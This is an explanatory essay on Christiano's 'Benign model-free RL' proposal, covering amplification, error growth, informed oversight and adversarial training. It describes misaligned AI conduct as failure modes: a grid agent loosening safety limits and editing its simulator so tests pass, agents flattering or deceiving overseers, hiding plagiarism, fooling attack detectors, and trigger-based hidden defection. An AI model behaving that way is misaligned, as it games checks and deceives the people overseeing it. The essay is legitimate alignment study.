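# Christiano's "Benign model-free RL": keeping reinforcement learners safe at every stage of training

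## What "benign" means and what the proposal was for

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (roughly, the study of how to get AI systems to try to do what people want), published "Benign model-free RL" on 19 March 2017. The post describes a way to train a series of increasingly powerful AI systems by reward so that none of them comes to work against its users. A trusted overseer trains a fast agent, becomes a better judge by calling that agent many times, and then trains the next agent. Christiano gave some informal arguments for the strategy but no experiments.

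### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, and a number called the reward scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that behaviour that scores well becomes more frequent. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

A commuter wants to get home quickly. Her reward is the minutes she saves, and her policy is her habits about which way to turn at each junction. If she learns model-free, she tries different routes and keeps the turns that led to short trips, without needing to know why the bridge is slow on Fridays. If she learns model-based, she builds a map of the city and its traffic and uses it to plan her route before she leaves. When the bridge closes, the model-based learner reroutes at once, while the model-free learner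 has to reach the closed bridge a few times before her habits change.

"Model-free" describes how the agent learns. A large neural network trained this way might still do something like planning internally. Christiano limited the post to model-free learning, and thought that model-based RL with extensive planning would probably be an obstacle for his wider programme.

### Why a fixed reward gets more dangerous

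The commuter's reward counts only minutes, so it doesn't penalize running red lights or driving across the neighbour's lawn. A poor driver with that reward mostly just gets home late, but a very skilled one discovers that the lawn is a short cut.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, traced one family of AI accidents to a wrong objective of this sort. These accidents include harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designer never meant. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalised the worry about growing competence as a theorem. In its model, a policy π leads to an outcome o with probability ρ(o | π). The designer's true reward over outcomes is too complex to write down, so the agent gets a proxy r instead. The agent knows exactly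 how the environment works and picks the policy that maximises Σ ρ(o | π) r(o).

Marklund and colleagues then compare two kinds of ignorance. A policy with no information about the world or the designer's wishes is like an untrained network driving a robot's joints. The robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but fairly safe. An agent that knows the world perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges everything to suit that reward, and the result can be far worse. They set a safety threshold between these two levels of value and call anything below it catastrophic. Their main result is a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy reward must carry to keep a capable agent above the threshold, and under their conditions that number is prohibitively large.

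Their example is a coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can patch either trick once somebody spots it, but she can't list all the others in advance.

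The theorem applies to a perfect maximiser of a reward that depends only on outcomes. Ordinary RL training doesn't quite produce one, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular system will go wrong. It does show how much the risk depends on the reward being *fixed*. One solution, which Marklund and colleagues also analyse, is to limit the agent's abilities, and the right limit even produces valuable outcomes. Christiano didn't want to limit them. In February 2017 he wrote that an agent with an imperfect reward will probably fail once it is sophisticated enough, unless the reward function becomes more sophisticated in parallel. His proposal is an attempt to improve the reward function as the agent improves.

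### From ALBA to the post of March 2017

In February 2016, Christiano had sketched a reward that grows in this way, under the name ALBA ("algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization"). He later called ALBA one implementation of the strategy in the 2017 post, and he thought the strategy was much more important than the implementation.

The goal came from "Prosaic AI alignment", which Christiano published on 19 November 2016. Prosaic AGI is his term for general AI that people build with known learning algorithms and a great deal of data and computation, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10% and argued that it should be the main target of alignment research.

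Christiano illustrated the danger with an imagined organisation that an RL system runs for profit. While the system is weak, shareholders and the law can restrain it. Once it is much stronger than they are, it may make money by extortion or by manipulating government policy, and nobody has a reward signal that would train it to represent the shareholders' interests instead. Deliberately handicapping such systems would help only while everyone kept to an agreement to do so, and anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage.

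Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano answered that showing it was impossible would require ruling out every method anyone might think of, and that no existing argument came close to doing so. He added that if the pessimists were right, the world would need to know early, because coordination between developers would then be the only option left.

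"Directions and desiderata for AI alignment" followed on 6 February 2017 and split the work into three research areas:

- **Reliability and robustness:** keeping a system from behaving arbitrarily badly on rare inputs or on inputs unlike those it trained on.
- **Reward learning:** building the reward from an overseer's judgements instead of writing it by hand.
- **Deliberation and amplification:** getting judgements that are better than an unaided human can give.

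The same post set three standards for any solution. A *secure* method works even if nature behaves like an adversary. Christiano accepted that the system might perform badly on some inputs, but required that it never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt its users. A *competitive* method produces AI as capable and efficient as anyone could build by any means, and the extra resources it needs shrink towards zero, as a share of the total, as systems improve. A *scalable* method works just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful, which probably rules out every hand-written reward function.

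Christiano knew these demands were severe, but he thought researchers should aim to meet them until someone found out why they couldn't be met. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone would find out. He thought people might spend years on provable robustness without either achieving it or hitting a clear obstacle, while ordinary systems turned out to be robust enough in practice. That seems a fair criticism of using the standards to allocate effort, but it has less force against using them to test whether a scheme deserves trust.

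Six weeks later, Christiano published "Benign model-free RL", which claimed that the three research areas might together be enough to produce a version of model-free RL that is both benign and competitive. He called this an intermediate goal. Other learning methods inside an AI system would also need aligned versions.

### Benign and malign

Christiano's shortest definition is in a reply to a critic of the programme, where he wrote that malign just means "actively optimizing for something bad". A benign agent doesn't do this. This is a low bar, and he acknowledged that a benign AI may still lead its user's thinking astray or blow up the world because it isn't competent enough. He gave the example of a window, which is benign but won't shield people from what they see through it.

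By June 2017, in a post called "Corrigibility", Christiano had a more demanding definition, on which a benign agent optimizes in accordance with our preferences. A window, which optimizes nothing, meets the earlier definition but not this one. The earlier, weaker definition fits the March post better. There Christiano treats performance as a separate claim. He needs a trained agent to stay benign on unfamiliar inputs, even if it is incompetent on them, and he needs a system not to pick up new preferences as amplification makes it more capable.

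In February 2018 he applied the same pair of words to failures. In a benign failure the system meets something new, doesn't know what to do, and acts erratically or falls to an outside attacker. In a malign failure it goes on behaving competently in the service of an unintended goal. Damage is a separate matter: a benign failure in a high-stakes setting can still be a catastrophe. (Marklund and colleagues use "benign" in the everyday sense, for reward hacking that does little harm, and the two usages are easy to confuse.)

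A benign agent can have any level of competence. In ALBA, Christiano used the phrase "aligned at capacity c" to describe both an agent's motive and its ability. It meant that, for every input, the agent tries to do what we want and has competence c. He came to think "benign" was a more promising concept, though still extremely informal.

Christiano uses "corrigibility" broadly, to mean a disposition to help people find and fix mistakes in the AI, stay informed about it and remain in control. He expected a benign agent that acts on its users' short-term preferences to be corrigible if they want it to be. Such an agent turns off when they press the button because they prefer that. More recent work uses the word more narrowly. For example, the 2026 paper *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels, and describes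 a way to build such a version of nearly any goal without losing performance. An agent could meet that definition and still be malign in Christiano's sense if it pursued a harmful goal until somebody changed it.

In "Clarifying AI alignment" (7 April 2018), Christiano wrote that an AI is aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if she believed that person wanted apples. Like "benign", "aligned" describes motive, but it is a stricter condition because the agent has to be trying to help, which an idle machine isn't. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the programme, objected that such a definition treats urgent problems as matters of "competence", including the risk that a well-meaning AI accidentally corrupts its users' values. The same objection applies to the definition of "benign".

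### Three test cases

Suppose an agent trained to sort medical records encounters a file format it has never seen and deletes half the archive. The failure is benign because the agent wasn't trying to do anything bad, even if many patients suffer as a result.

Harmful side effects that the agent did not seek are harder to classify. If the agent simply didn't know that its action would flood the basement, Christiano's 2018 post treats this as a gap in knowledge, and the agent is still benign. The grid-running agent doesn't want a blackout either, but its failure is malign because the danger comes from the skill it applies to a goal nobody intended. The distinction depends on the goal the agent is using its skill to pursue, not on whether it wanted the harm for its own sake. Christiano conceded that the line is not always crisp. He gave the example of a system that predicts what a human prefers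 and then searches every strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. Even a small error in the prediction gives the search a goal at odds with the human's, so a prediction error becomes a malign failure.

An agent that deceives its overseer to gain reward seems clearly malign. It uses its model of the overseer against them, which is malign even if the lie is about something trivial. But a policy might also produce false reassurances merely because training reinforced them, with nothing inside it that aims at reward. The two may look identical from outside. Christiano noted that RL need not produce a policy that tries to get reward, only one that gets a lot of it during training. He also admitted that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to an AI, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to conclude that this is what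 people are after.

### Does "aligned" mean anything apart from capacity?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected to the concept on this point. He thought ALBA was good in practice but confused in principle, because he saw no sense of "aligned" that was distinct from capacity. He imagined a reward r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in the few odd ones that people thought to test. A human trains the first agent on an approximation of r, a stronger version of that agent sets the reward for the second, and so on, with the rewards converging on r. The agents' goals don't drift along the chain, but their capacity grows until one is powerful enough to take over. It does so in full agreement with its overseer, which has the same objective, then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer tracks happiness and maximises r there.

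Christiano replied by dropping the mention of capacity and speaking only of an agent that does its best to give people what they want. If an agent picks r for its successor, and humans can clearly see that maximising r is against their interests, it has already failed to do its best for them. An agent might still fail through ignorance or by generalising badly, but he wanted to take those problems one at a time. Armstrong asked whether establishing what humans really want, including in exotic situations, was any easier than assuming a friendly first AI. Christiano said that he didn't know what Armstrong wanted even in mundane situations but could still try to help him get it, even if Armstrong were an alien.

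Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question of what "benign" means. Armstrong's chain requires every agent to maximise one fixed function. He is right about such agents, and Marklund and colleagues later proved much the same thing. But an agent that is trying to help, and treats its current idea of what people want as a guess, is not that kind of maximiser, and we can describe its motive without first saying how intelligent it is.

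Armstrong's worry remains in another form. When Christiano granted that a learned system "may generalize catastrophically to unseen situations", Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered it a separate problem of robust machine learning, which would arise even with a perfect reward function. Armstrong did not accept that the problems were separate, and said that ALBA seemed needlessly complicated if nothing was wrong with the reward. Christiano's reply therefore saves the concept of a benign agent, informally, but leaves open whether any training process produces one.

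## How the training loop works and why it might stay benign

### One full cycle

The loop starts with a human expert, H, whom Christiano assumes to be benign. H scores a sample of the actions of a new agent, A, and a learned reward function extends those scores to the actions H never sees. RL then trains A on that reward. Extra training, such as a search for inputs on which A behaves terribly, should keep A benign in situations unlike those it was trained on.

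A runs much faster than H but is less capable. Christiano describes its abilities as roughly the "intersection" of H's abilities and the RL algorithm's, meaning that A can do a task if H can do it and the algorithm can learn it. Repeating this step alone would therefore produce weaker and weaker agents.

Amplification makes H a stronger overseer by letting H consult A. In Christiano's example, H gets an hour to think about a decision and may consult A thousands of times. The combined system is called Hᴬ, and its output is H's final decision. Running Hᴬ takes thousands of times as many resources as running A, but Hᴬ only has to supervise. Christiano's earlier post *Capability amplification* (2016) gives a small example in which somebody asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A can't answer that, so H breaks it into questions A can answer. H asks how people measure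 solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

Hᴬ now becomes the overseer and trains A⁺, which runs as fast as A but is more capable. A⁺ might answer the solubility question directly. H then makes thousands of calls to A⁺, which together form Hᴬ⁺, and the cycle repeats. If each overseer makes 1,000 calls and little capability is lost in training, Hᴬ⁺ does the work of about a million calls to A.

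In ALBA, each agent learns to maximise the overseer's immediate approval of its next action rather than the sum of its future rewards. An agent therefore shows foresight only to the extent that its overseer thought about long-term consequences when scoring its actions.

### One agent that helps to judge itself

Christiano thought a long sequence of separate agents was the easiest version to analyse. But it was costly and unlike current practice, and he would have been surprised if it worked. He also described a version that trains a single agent continuously, in which H consults the current A to judge A's own actions. The agent at each moment therefore oversees the agent at the next moment, which starts from its predecessor's state.

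A's answers now influence its own reward. Suppose A gives H a slightly flattering account of what it has just done. H gives a higher score, training reinforces the flattery, and the next version of A gives more flattering accounts. Christiano warned that training could settle into "unattractive equilibria" of this kind, where the reward A has distorted favours further distortion.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a simple case. A language model answers the same question many times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. Training then pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. A model that initially gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time will end up always wrong, even without any intent to manipulate anyone.

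The problem also appears when a language model grades its own work in words. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes loops in which one model both writes and judges, and learns to exploit its own evaluation habits. Another survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites evidence that the judged score can keep rising while true quality falls, even if the model's weights stay fixed.

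Christiano offered two remedies. H can sometimes judge without consulting A, or can consult an old version of A, a trick that sometimes stabilises programs that learn games by playing against themselves. When H judges without A, A can't influence that part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for a model that predicts what an environment will show an agent. The model can raise its score by inserting praise of itself into its predictions, so part of the reward comes from a rule-based check that praise can't affect. But such a check only works where a rule can settle the case, and H's unaided judgement is likewise weakest on hard cases, where H most needs A's help. An old version of A can help with harder cases, though it may share the new version's faults.

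Christiano acknowledged that both remedies bring back the sequence of separate agents, though perhaps with less computation. He expected a more serious problem if safe training required limiting the learning algorithm so that each agent is only a little more capable than the last. Developers can do that with separate agents, but it's not obvious how to do it with a single agent that never stops learning.

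### The induction

Christiano's first claim is that all of these agents are benign. The argument is an induction: show that the first item in a chain has a property, show that each item passes it to the next, and conclude that every item has it. The base case is that H is benign. There are two premises:

- **Training:** if the overseer is benign, and reward learning and robustness both work, then the agent it trains is benign.
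- **Amplification:** if an agent is benign, and capability amplification works, then the amplified agent is benign.

So H produces a benign A, A produces a benign Hᴬ, Hᴬ produces a benign A⁺, and so on. ALBA rested on the same two steps. Its Oversight Lemma covered training an agent with an aligned overseer, and its Bootstrapping Lemma covered building a stronger aligned agent from a weaker one. ALBA's argument was about agents "aligned at capacity c", so it had to track motive and ability together. The 2017 post separates the two and covers ability in a second claim, about performance. Christiano said he had formalised neither claim and that a complete formalisation might not be possible.

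The induction is valid, but the word "work" covers almost everything that needs to be proved. Christiano still had to show that some training process meets the training premise, and that a system made of benign parts is benign.

Stuart Armstrong's worry about growing capacity also bears on whether alignment passes from each agent to its successor, since an agent may be "nice" only because it is too weak to do harm or hasn't thought of certain plans. Christiano confirmed that he meant a more demanding property, where an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and also assesses its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including this tendency to preserve it. Armstrong agreed that such a property would pass from each agent to the next but found it much less intuitive. He suspected that any property strong enough to do this would either be very narrow or already contain a full account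 of good values.

At least one candidate seems to fall in between. This agent treats its idea of what people want as a guess, so it asks them for feedback and defers to them. It could pass this habit on without a complete theory of their values, but it is less clear whether the habit would survive many rounds of training.

### How errors grow

No real agent is benign with certainty. Suppose that A behaves malignly in one call in a billion (the numbers here are illustrative, not Christiano's). Suppose also that Hᴬ makes 1,000 calls to A, that one bad call spoils its result, and that A⁺ fails as often as the overseer that trained it. If the failures are independent, each round turns a failure rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^1000, which is close to 1,000p while p is small. The rate rises from one in a billion to about one in a million after the first round, about one in a thousand after the second,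 and 63% after the third. After the fourth, failure is practically certain.

Christiano noted in the March post that the error probability might grow exponentially in this way. He therefore required the amplification step to keep failures rare as well. He had sketched a method for this, called "reliability amplification", in October 2016. Three copies of an agent talk, each proposes an action, and all three vote on which proposals they approve of. The system picks at random from the proposals with the most approval. If benign copies can recognise good proposals, it takes two bad copies to spoil the result. If each copy fails with probability ε, that happens with probability about 3ε².

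If every call in the illustration goes through such a vote, a round turns ε into roughly 3,000ε², which is smaller than ε only when ε is below one in 3,000. An agent that starts at one in a billion becomes more reliable with every round, but one that starts at one in a thousand still gets worse.

This is the best case for voting. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks an answer at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need roughly equal abilities, because a malicious superintelligence would have far too much influence over a discussion with two well-meaning humans. And if some input makes almost every copy fail, voting makes failure on that input more likely.

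*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a more exact condition for long chains of reasoning. A step fails if no copy proposes a sound move, or if the selector misses a sound move that was proposed. If each step's chance of failing is at most δ divided by the number of steps, the whole chain succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, even when errors at different steps depend on each other. For 1,000 steps and a 1% overall failure rate, each step can have a failure rate of at most one in 100,000. Repeated voting can reach that rate even with quite poor judges. If a judge picks the better of two proposals only 60% of the time, about 580 independent votes bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in 100,000. But the judge has to be right more often than not, and a persuasive malign agent could remove that small advantage.

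Assuming that A⁺ inherits its overseer's failures may be too pessimistic for RL. An agent that imitates its overseer copies the bad actions along with the good ones, but an agent that learns from reward might not. If the overseer fails 1% of the time and scores run from 0 to 1, the failures shift an action's average reward by at most 0.01. A terrible action still scores badly, so the agent should still avoid it. Christiano thought reliability might still be a problem because RL algorithms don't learn perfectly.

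Richard Möhn, whom Christiano funded, set out to test this. He planned to add overseer failures to an existing amplification system and measure the effect, first with supervised learning (training on example answers) and then with RL. In his first experiments, with a tiny model on easy tasks, the trained agent became more reliable than the amplified overseer that trained it. Möhn called this result encouraging, but said his other results either confirmed what he already understood about the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He left alignment research in 2020, and his public work includes no results for RL, the case that matters most here.

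Smaller steps in capability make each new agent easier to oversee, but they require more rounds, each of which can fail. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this trade-off by multiplying the success probabilities of all the rounds. Their overseers played games against stronger language models that tried to defeat them. They rated the players with Elo scores, a chess system in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. When the strongest agent was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. All four rates were lower for stronger agents.

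These figures are more relevant to what happens after the induction has failed, and they suggest that later overseers can't be relied on to catch a malign agent. They don't give the odds that Christiano's loop works. The agents in the games were adversaries from the start, whereas the induction is meant to prevent adversaries from arising, and the overseers in the games didn't have thousands of calls to a trusted assistant.

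### Whether the last agent matches the best RL

A safe sequence of agents would be of little use if it stopped at mediocre performance. Christiano's second claim is that the final agent performs as well as the state of the art in RL, given three conditions:

- **Crossing:** for every level of capability short of the maximum, there is some agent below that level whose amplified version is above it.
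- **Monotonicity:** if A is at least as capable as B, then Hᴬ is at least as capable as Hᴮ.
- **Training:** the trained agent is at least as capable as the weaker of its overseer and the RL algorithm.

*Capability amplification* examines the crossing condition through what Christiano calls obstructions. An obstruction divides all policies into a lower and an upper group, such that no amplification of a lower policy matches any upper one. One possible example is the task of writing a good textbook on general relativity using people who have never learned calculus and who each work for a single day. Probably none of them could understand the theory in a day, so the group would have to understand it collectively and still write correct sentences about it. Christiano said that this "sounds like a hard problem". If no arrangement of people can do it, the crossing condition fails.

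Suppose, though, that all three conditions hold and that capability lies on a single scale. Let R be the best that the RL algorithm can do, and let S be the supremum of the agents' capabilities, meaning the lowest level that no agent in the sequence exceeds. Assume that S is below R. By the crossing condition, there is a level B below S from which amplification raises capability above S. Since B is below the supremum, some agent is at least as capable as B, and by monotonicity its amplified version is also above S. The RL algorithm can exceed S too, so the next trained agent exceeds S. This contradicts the definition of S, so S equals R. Applying the crossing condition at R shows that the sequence reaches R after finitely many rounds, as long as R is not the greatest capability possible.

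Christiano thought of capability as a lattice rather than a single scale, so two agents may each be better at something, with one writing better code and the other knowing more biology. The argument has a gap on a lattice. Suppose the RL algorithm can reach 6 in coding and 5 in biology, and the current agent has 5 in both. Amplification raises biology to 6 and leaves coding at 5. The overseer is now strictly better than the agent, so amplification has crossed that level. But the algorithm can't learn any more biology, and the overseer is no better at coding, so the next agent has 5 in both again.

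All three conditions can hold in this example, for instance if amplification could improve coding only with the help of much better biology skills. The argument therefore needs at least one further assumption, that short of R, amplification always improves some skill that the RL algorithm can still learn. This may well be true in practice, because improving one skill often helps with others. Christiano warned that his argument relied on a "leaky abstraction" of capabilities.

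### What it would cost

Whether the scheme is competitive depends on its overhead, which Christiano estimated for one agent as follows:

overhead = slowdown from reward learning and robustness + (overseer calls per agent call × cost of an overseer call relative to an agent call)

Christiano said he would be happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%. The 0.01% means that training calls the overseer once for every 10,000 calls to the agent, and the 1000 means that each overseer call uses as much computation as 1,000 agent calls. The formula suits computation better than human time. If training took a billion agent calls, the overseer would make 100,000 judgements, and at an hour of human work each, that is about 50 years of full-time labour.

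Training a sequence of N agents would take N times as long as training one if they all needed the same amount of training, which Christiano thought unworkable. But earlier agents are less capable and may need less training. If each takes a fifth as long to train as the next, all the earlier agents together add 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or 25% of the final agent's training time. With the 20% overhead on every agent, the total is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the time needed to train the final agent without safeguards.

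The competitive standard also requires the overhead to shrink as learning algorithms improve, which these examples don't show. Christiano thought it plausible that the overhead would shrink, partly because a concept such as "defer to human control" may not get proportionally harder to learn as the agent's work gets harder. Adversarial training might also improve the agent's performance enough to offset some of the overhead it adds.

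### The odds, the scope and Taylor's objections

Christiano saw "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%," that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free RL agents. He called the existing scheme "extremely incomplete", so the estimate is for the strategy after further work. It doesn't cover whether a complete AI system would be safe or whether developers would adopt the method. His biggest technical doubt was whether anyone could make agents robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general. He thought the strategy would also apply to techniques like evolution, which people had considered especially bad for control.

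The scheme covers only components that learn end to end. Christiano expected the obstacle to be planning in model-based RL, which includes a search that the induction doesn't cover. In March 2018 he described such a system, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. It predicts the results of long sequences of actions and searches for the sequences that people would rate most highly. He argued that this search would find plans that look good on the sensors without being good, because controlling what the sensors show is usually easier than improving the world.

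Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher who had worked at MIRI, raised the same limit in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* (2017). She argued that ALBA could compete only with systems that get their power from learning. Agents reason as well as learn, and philosophy, unlike object recognition, provides little feedback to learn from. A rival might build an AI that closely resembles a human brain, or one that reasons according to a theory people have worked out, and ALBA would have no equivalent.

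Christiano agreed that AI has other sources of power, but said that learning was already the dominant one and posed much harder safety problems than the other techniques under discussion. Learning was also where he got stuck when he tried to analyse alternatives such as evolution. In a related discussion, he said that search could be added to ALBA straightforwardly if someone found a way to make amplified systems harder to attack. That seems to move the planning problem more than solve it. Still, his focus on learning has held up well, since learned networks are now central to the most capable AI systems.

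Taylor also thought that ALBA rested on plausibility arguments, which are hard to act on. An argument that amplification plausibly works doesn't give a researcher a strong model of why it would, and without such a model there is little basis for a proof. Christiano replied that he had strong intuitions that the approach was workable. He expected to change direction many times, but thought he would either succeed or learn something substantial.

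Her more fundamental objection was that formally analysing amplification or oversight requires a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and that nobody had a model under which the scheme would work. Christiano thought researchers could manage with cruder abstractions such as "optimization power". He didn't expect a formal proof for amplification, but aimed for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions, with very good evidence for each.

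A reader then asked how anyone could gather such evidence about a process that contains an opaque learned model. Christiano replied that people can test competence empirically, so the harder task is to show that the process doesn't optimize for something bad. He compared the learned model to a toaster, which he would happily use without understanding its design if he had watched all of the engineer's work and the engineer was less capable than he was. The comparison works for an agent that is weaker than its overseer, as the loop is designed to guarantee at each step, but it offers little reassurance about an agent that has learned something its overseer can't follow.

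## Whether training can produce a benign agent

The first premise of the induction, that a benign overseer can train a benign agent, depends on reward learning and robustness. Christiano's 2017 post mentions adversarial training only as an example of the extra work robustness might take, and his posts from 2016 explain what an overseer must know to give correct rewards. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he still considered both problems hard. He wrote that, in RL from human feedback, consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might turn on its users too quickly for anyone to correct it.

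### What the overseer has to know

Christiano set out the first difficulty in "The informed oversight problem" (2016). An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B scores y based on x, y, and perhaps some information about how A arrived at y. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, so errors in B's scores distort what A learns.

In Christiano's loop, B is smarter than A because B is a human working with thousands of calls to an earlier agent. That might be enough for B to evaluate A's actions, since a strong chess player can usually tell whether a weaker player's move is good and can often guess its purpose. But B can be smarter overall and still miss things that A has noticed. RL adjusts A over a huge number of attempts, and what A learns is stored in its weights, where B can't simply read it. Christiano later described informed oversight as being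 able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, which is a much stronger requirement than being smarter than A.

Suppose A's job is to write an original story. A saw millions of stories in training and reworks an obscure one. To catch this, B might have to search everything ever published, while A only had to remember one story. If B penalises the copies it catches, training favours copies that B doesn't catch. When A looks up stories in an external memory, B can check which ones A read, but B has no record to check if the story is stored in A's weights.

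Asking A to explain how it wrote the story, and giving it a bonus when the explanation exposes a problem B would have missed, doesn't fix this. If, for illustration, A's best original story scores 5, an undetected copy scores 8, and an exposed copy scores 0, then with a bonus of 2, A gets 2 for copying and revealing the source but 8 for copying and keeping quiet, so it learns to keep quiet. With a bonus of 10, A gets 10 for copying and revealing the source, more than the 5 for an original story, so it learns to plagiarise and then report it. To make A reveal copying but still prefer original work, the bonus would have to be both above 8 and below 5, which is impossible. Rewarding every plausible explanation doesn't help either, since B can't distinguish a true account of original work from a false one.

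William Saunders, another alignment researcher, proposed combining rare detection with heavy penalties in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If B catches a forbidden action with some small probability, the penalty can be inversely proportional to that probability, so that the expected penalty outweighs the gain for any agent that can recognize the action as forbidden. In the story example, copying gains 3 points, so if B catches one copy in a million, the penalty has to be about 3 million. A training run with 100,000 judgements would then have about a 90% chance of never applying the penalty, even if A copied every time. A would have to learn about the penalty other than by experiencing it, and a single false alarm would overwhelm everything else it had learned.

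Wei Dai asked why B couldn't give a low score to any action it didn't understand. Christiano replied that this would be safe but uncompetitive. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and an agent that never took them would lose to one that did. Amplification might not solve this, because by the time B understood one such action, a more capable agent would have found others. Rewarding good results whether or not B understands the actions behind them could let an agent earn reward by faking the results. In Christiano's example, an agent defends a computer network and earns reward whenever no attack is visible. It can earn the same reward by fooling whatever B uses to detect attacks.

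### X and only X

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a related objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). Developers who want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can easily test whether it does so and how many moves it takes, and can train on the result. But a program that passes might also modulate the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. The developers want a program that solves the cube and does nothing else, but nobody knows how to write a test that rules out every possible hidden behavior.

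Part of Yudkowsky's objection is that a careful team has to solve new problems before training, while a careless team can train on the test for X straight away. He thought difficulties like these could plausibly add two years to a project. He also thought exact imitation of a human would avoid the problem, since the imitation would have only the human's own properties. Christiano agreed, but considered perfect imitation implausible and wasn't relying on it.

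Christiano offered an answer in two steps. The first is informed oversight. If A proposes an action that it has optimised for some undesirable outcome, a smarter overseer, B, with insight into A's thinking should be able to recognise this. One way to provide that insight is to let A share weights with a second system that generates explanations, so that both can use what A has learned. This covers only the actions B examines, so the second step requires methods that find the situations in which A is especially likely to behave badly, or show that there are none. Christiano called both steps hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either.

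Dai found a case that the first step doesn't obviously cover. Because training keeps whatever scores well, it could produce an agent whose thoughts about something unrelated to deception happen to trigger a flaw in B's judgement. B might catch an agent that is thinking about how to deceive it, but here there is no bad intention to find. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whom Christiano had mentored at OpenAI, replied that training changes an agent gradually, so an overseer that inspects the whole history could catch such a problem as it develops. He admitted that what the overseer should look for was still "a very open question".

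### Searching for the bad input

Even a perfect reward only shapes behaviour on the inputs that come up in training. Adversarial training tries to bring up the dangerous ones on purpose. Christiano described a version in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), where a catastrophe is anything too bad to allow even once, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian at 65 mph in a residential area. Before each real task, the system runs a game:

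1. An adversary plays the part of the environment and tries to create a situation in which the agent fails catastrophically.
2. The overseer reads the transcript and judges whether the agent made a catastrophic decision in a plausible situation.
3. If it did, the agent trains on that transcript with a reward of −1, the adversary earns +1, and the count starts again.
4. Once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row, the agent goes on to the real task.

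If the adversary could try every possible environment, a competent agent would provably learn a policy that never fails catastrophically. That search takes exponential time, so training has to use a trained adversary instead.

Adversarial training works only if the adversary finds the inputs that make the agent fail and the overseer recognises the failures. A human can recognise a weak agent's failures, but a strong agent's catastrophic action may look harmless. Christiano therefore wanted the overseer to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the agent and has a solution to informed oversight. Adversarial training doesn't solve the plagiarism problem, because an overseer that misses the copying will also miss it in the adversary's tests.

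Finding the agent's failures is just as hard. In "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance" (February 2018), Christiano imagined that it takes 2ᴺ seconds to find the Nth failure. A day of searching would then find 16 failures and a year would find 24. A million copies of the agent, deployed for a year, would run into 44. The year of testing would therefore miss 20 failures that occur in deployment, and doubling the testing time would find only one of them.

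### Inputs that no adversary can construct

An adversary can't produce some inputs however long it searches. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger discussed an example of Christiano's that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has found. An agent could behave perfectly until it sees those primes. It could check them with one multiplication, but the adversary can't find them, and somebody may well publish them one day. A more ordinary trigger is a future date, which the agent could confirm from the news. The adversary can type in the date, but it can't write next year's actual news.

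Hubinger also considered how well a clean training record predicts later behavior. Suppose that an agent has behaved acceptably on m steps, that every step has the same unknown chance of going wrong, and that all values of this chance were equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next n steps is then n/(m + n + 1). After a billion clean steps, the risk is about 0.1% over the next million and about 50% over the next billion. This guarantee is weak, and it no longer holds if the agent can tell training from deployment.

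Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates how the agent would behave on inputs of that kind. Hubinger's version trains the agent to reduce the probability that such an input turns up in deployment multiplied by the probability that the agent behaves unacceptably on it. The descriptions need limits, since every agent fails on "inputs that would make this agent want to kill everyone". The overseer must also understand how the agent works internally, because it has to make its estimate without seeing the agent respond.

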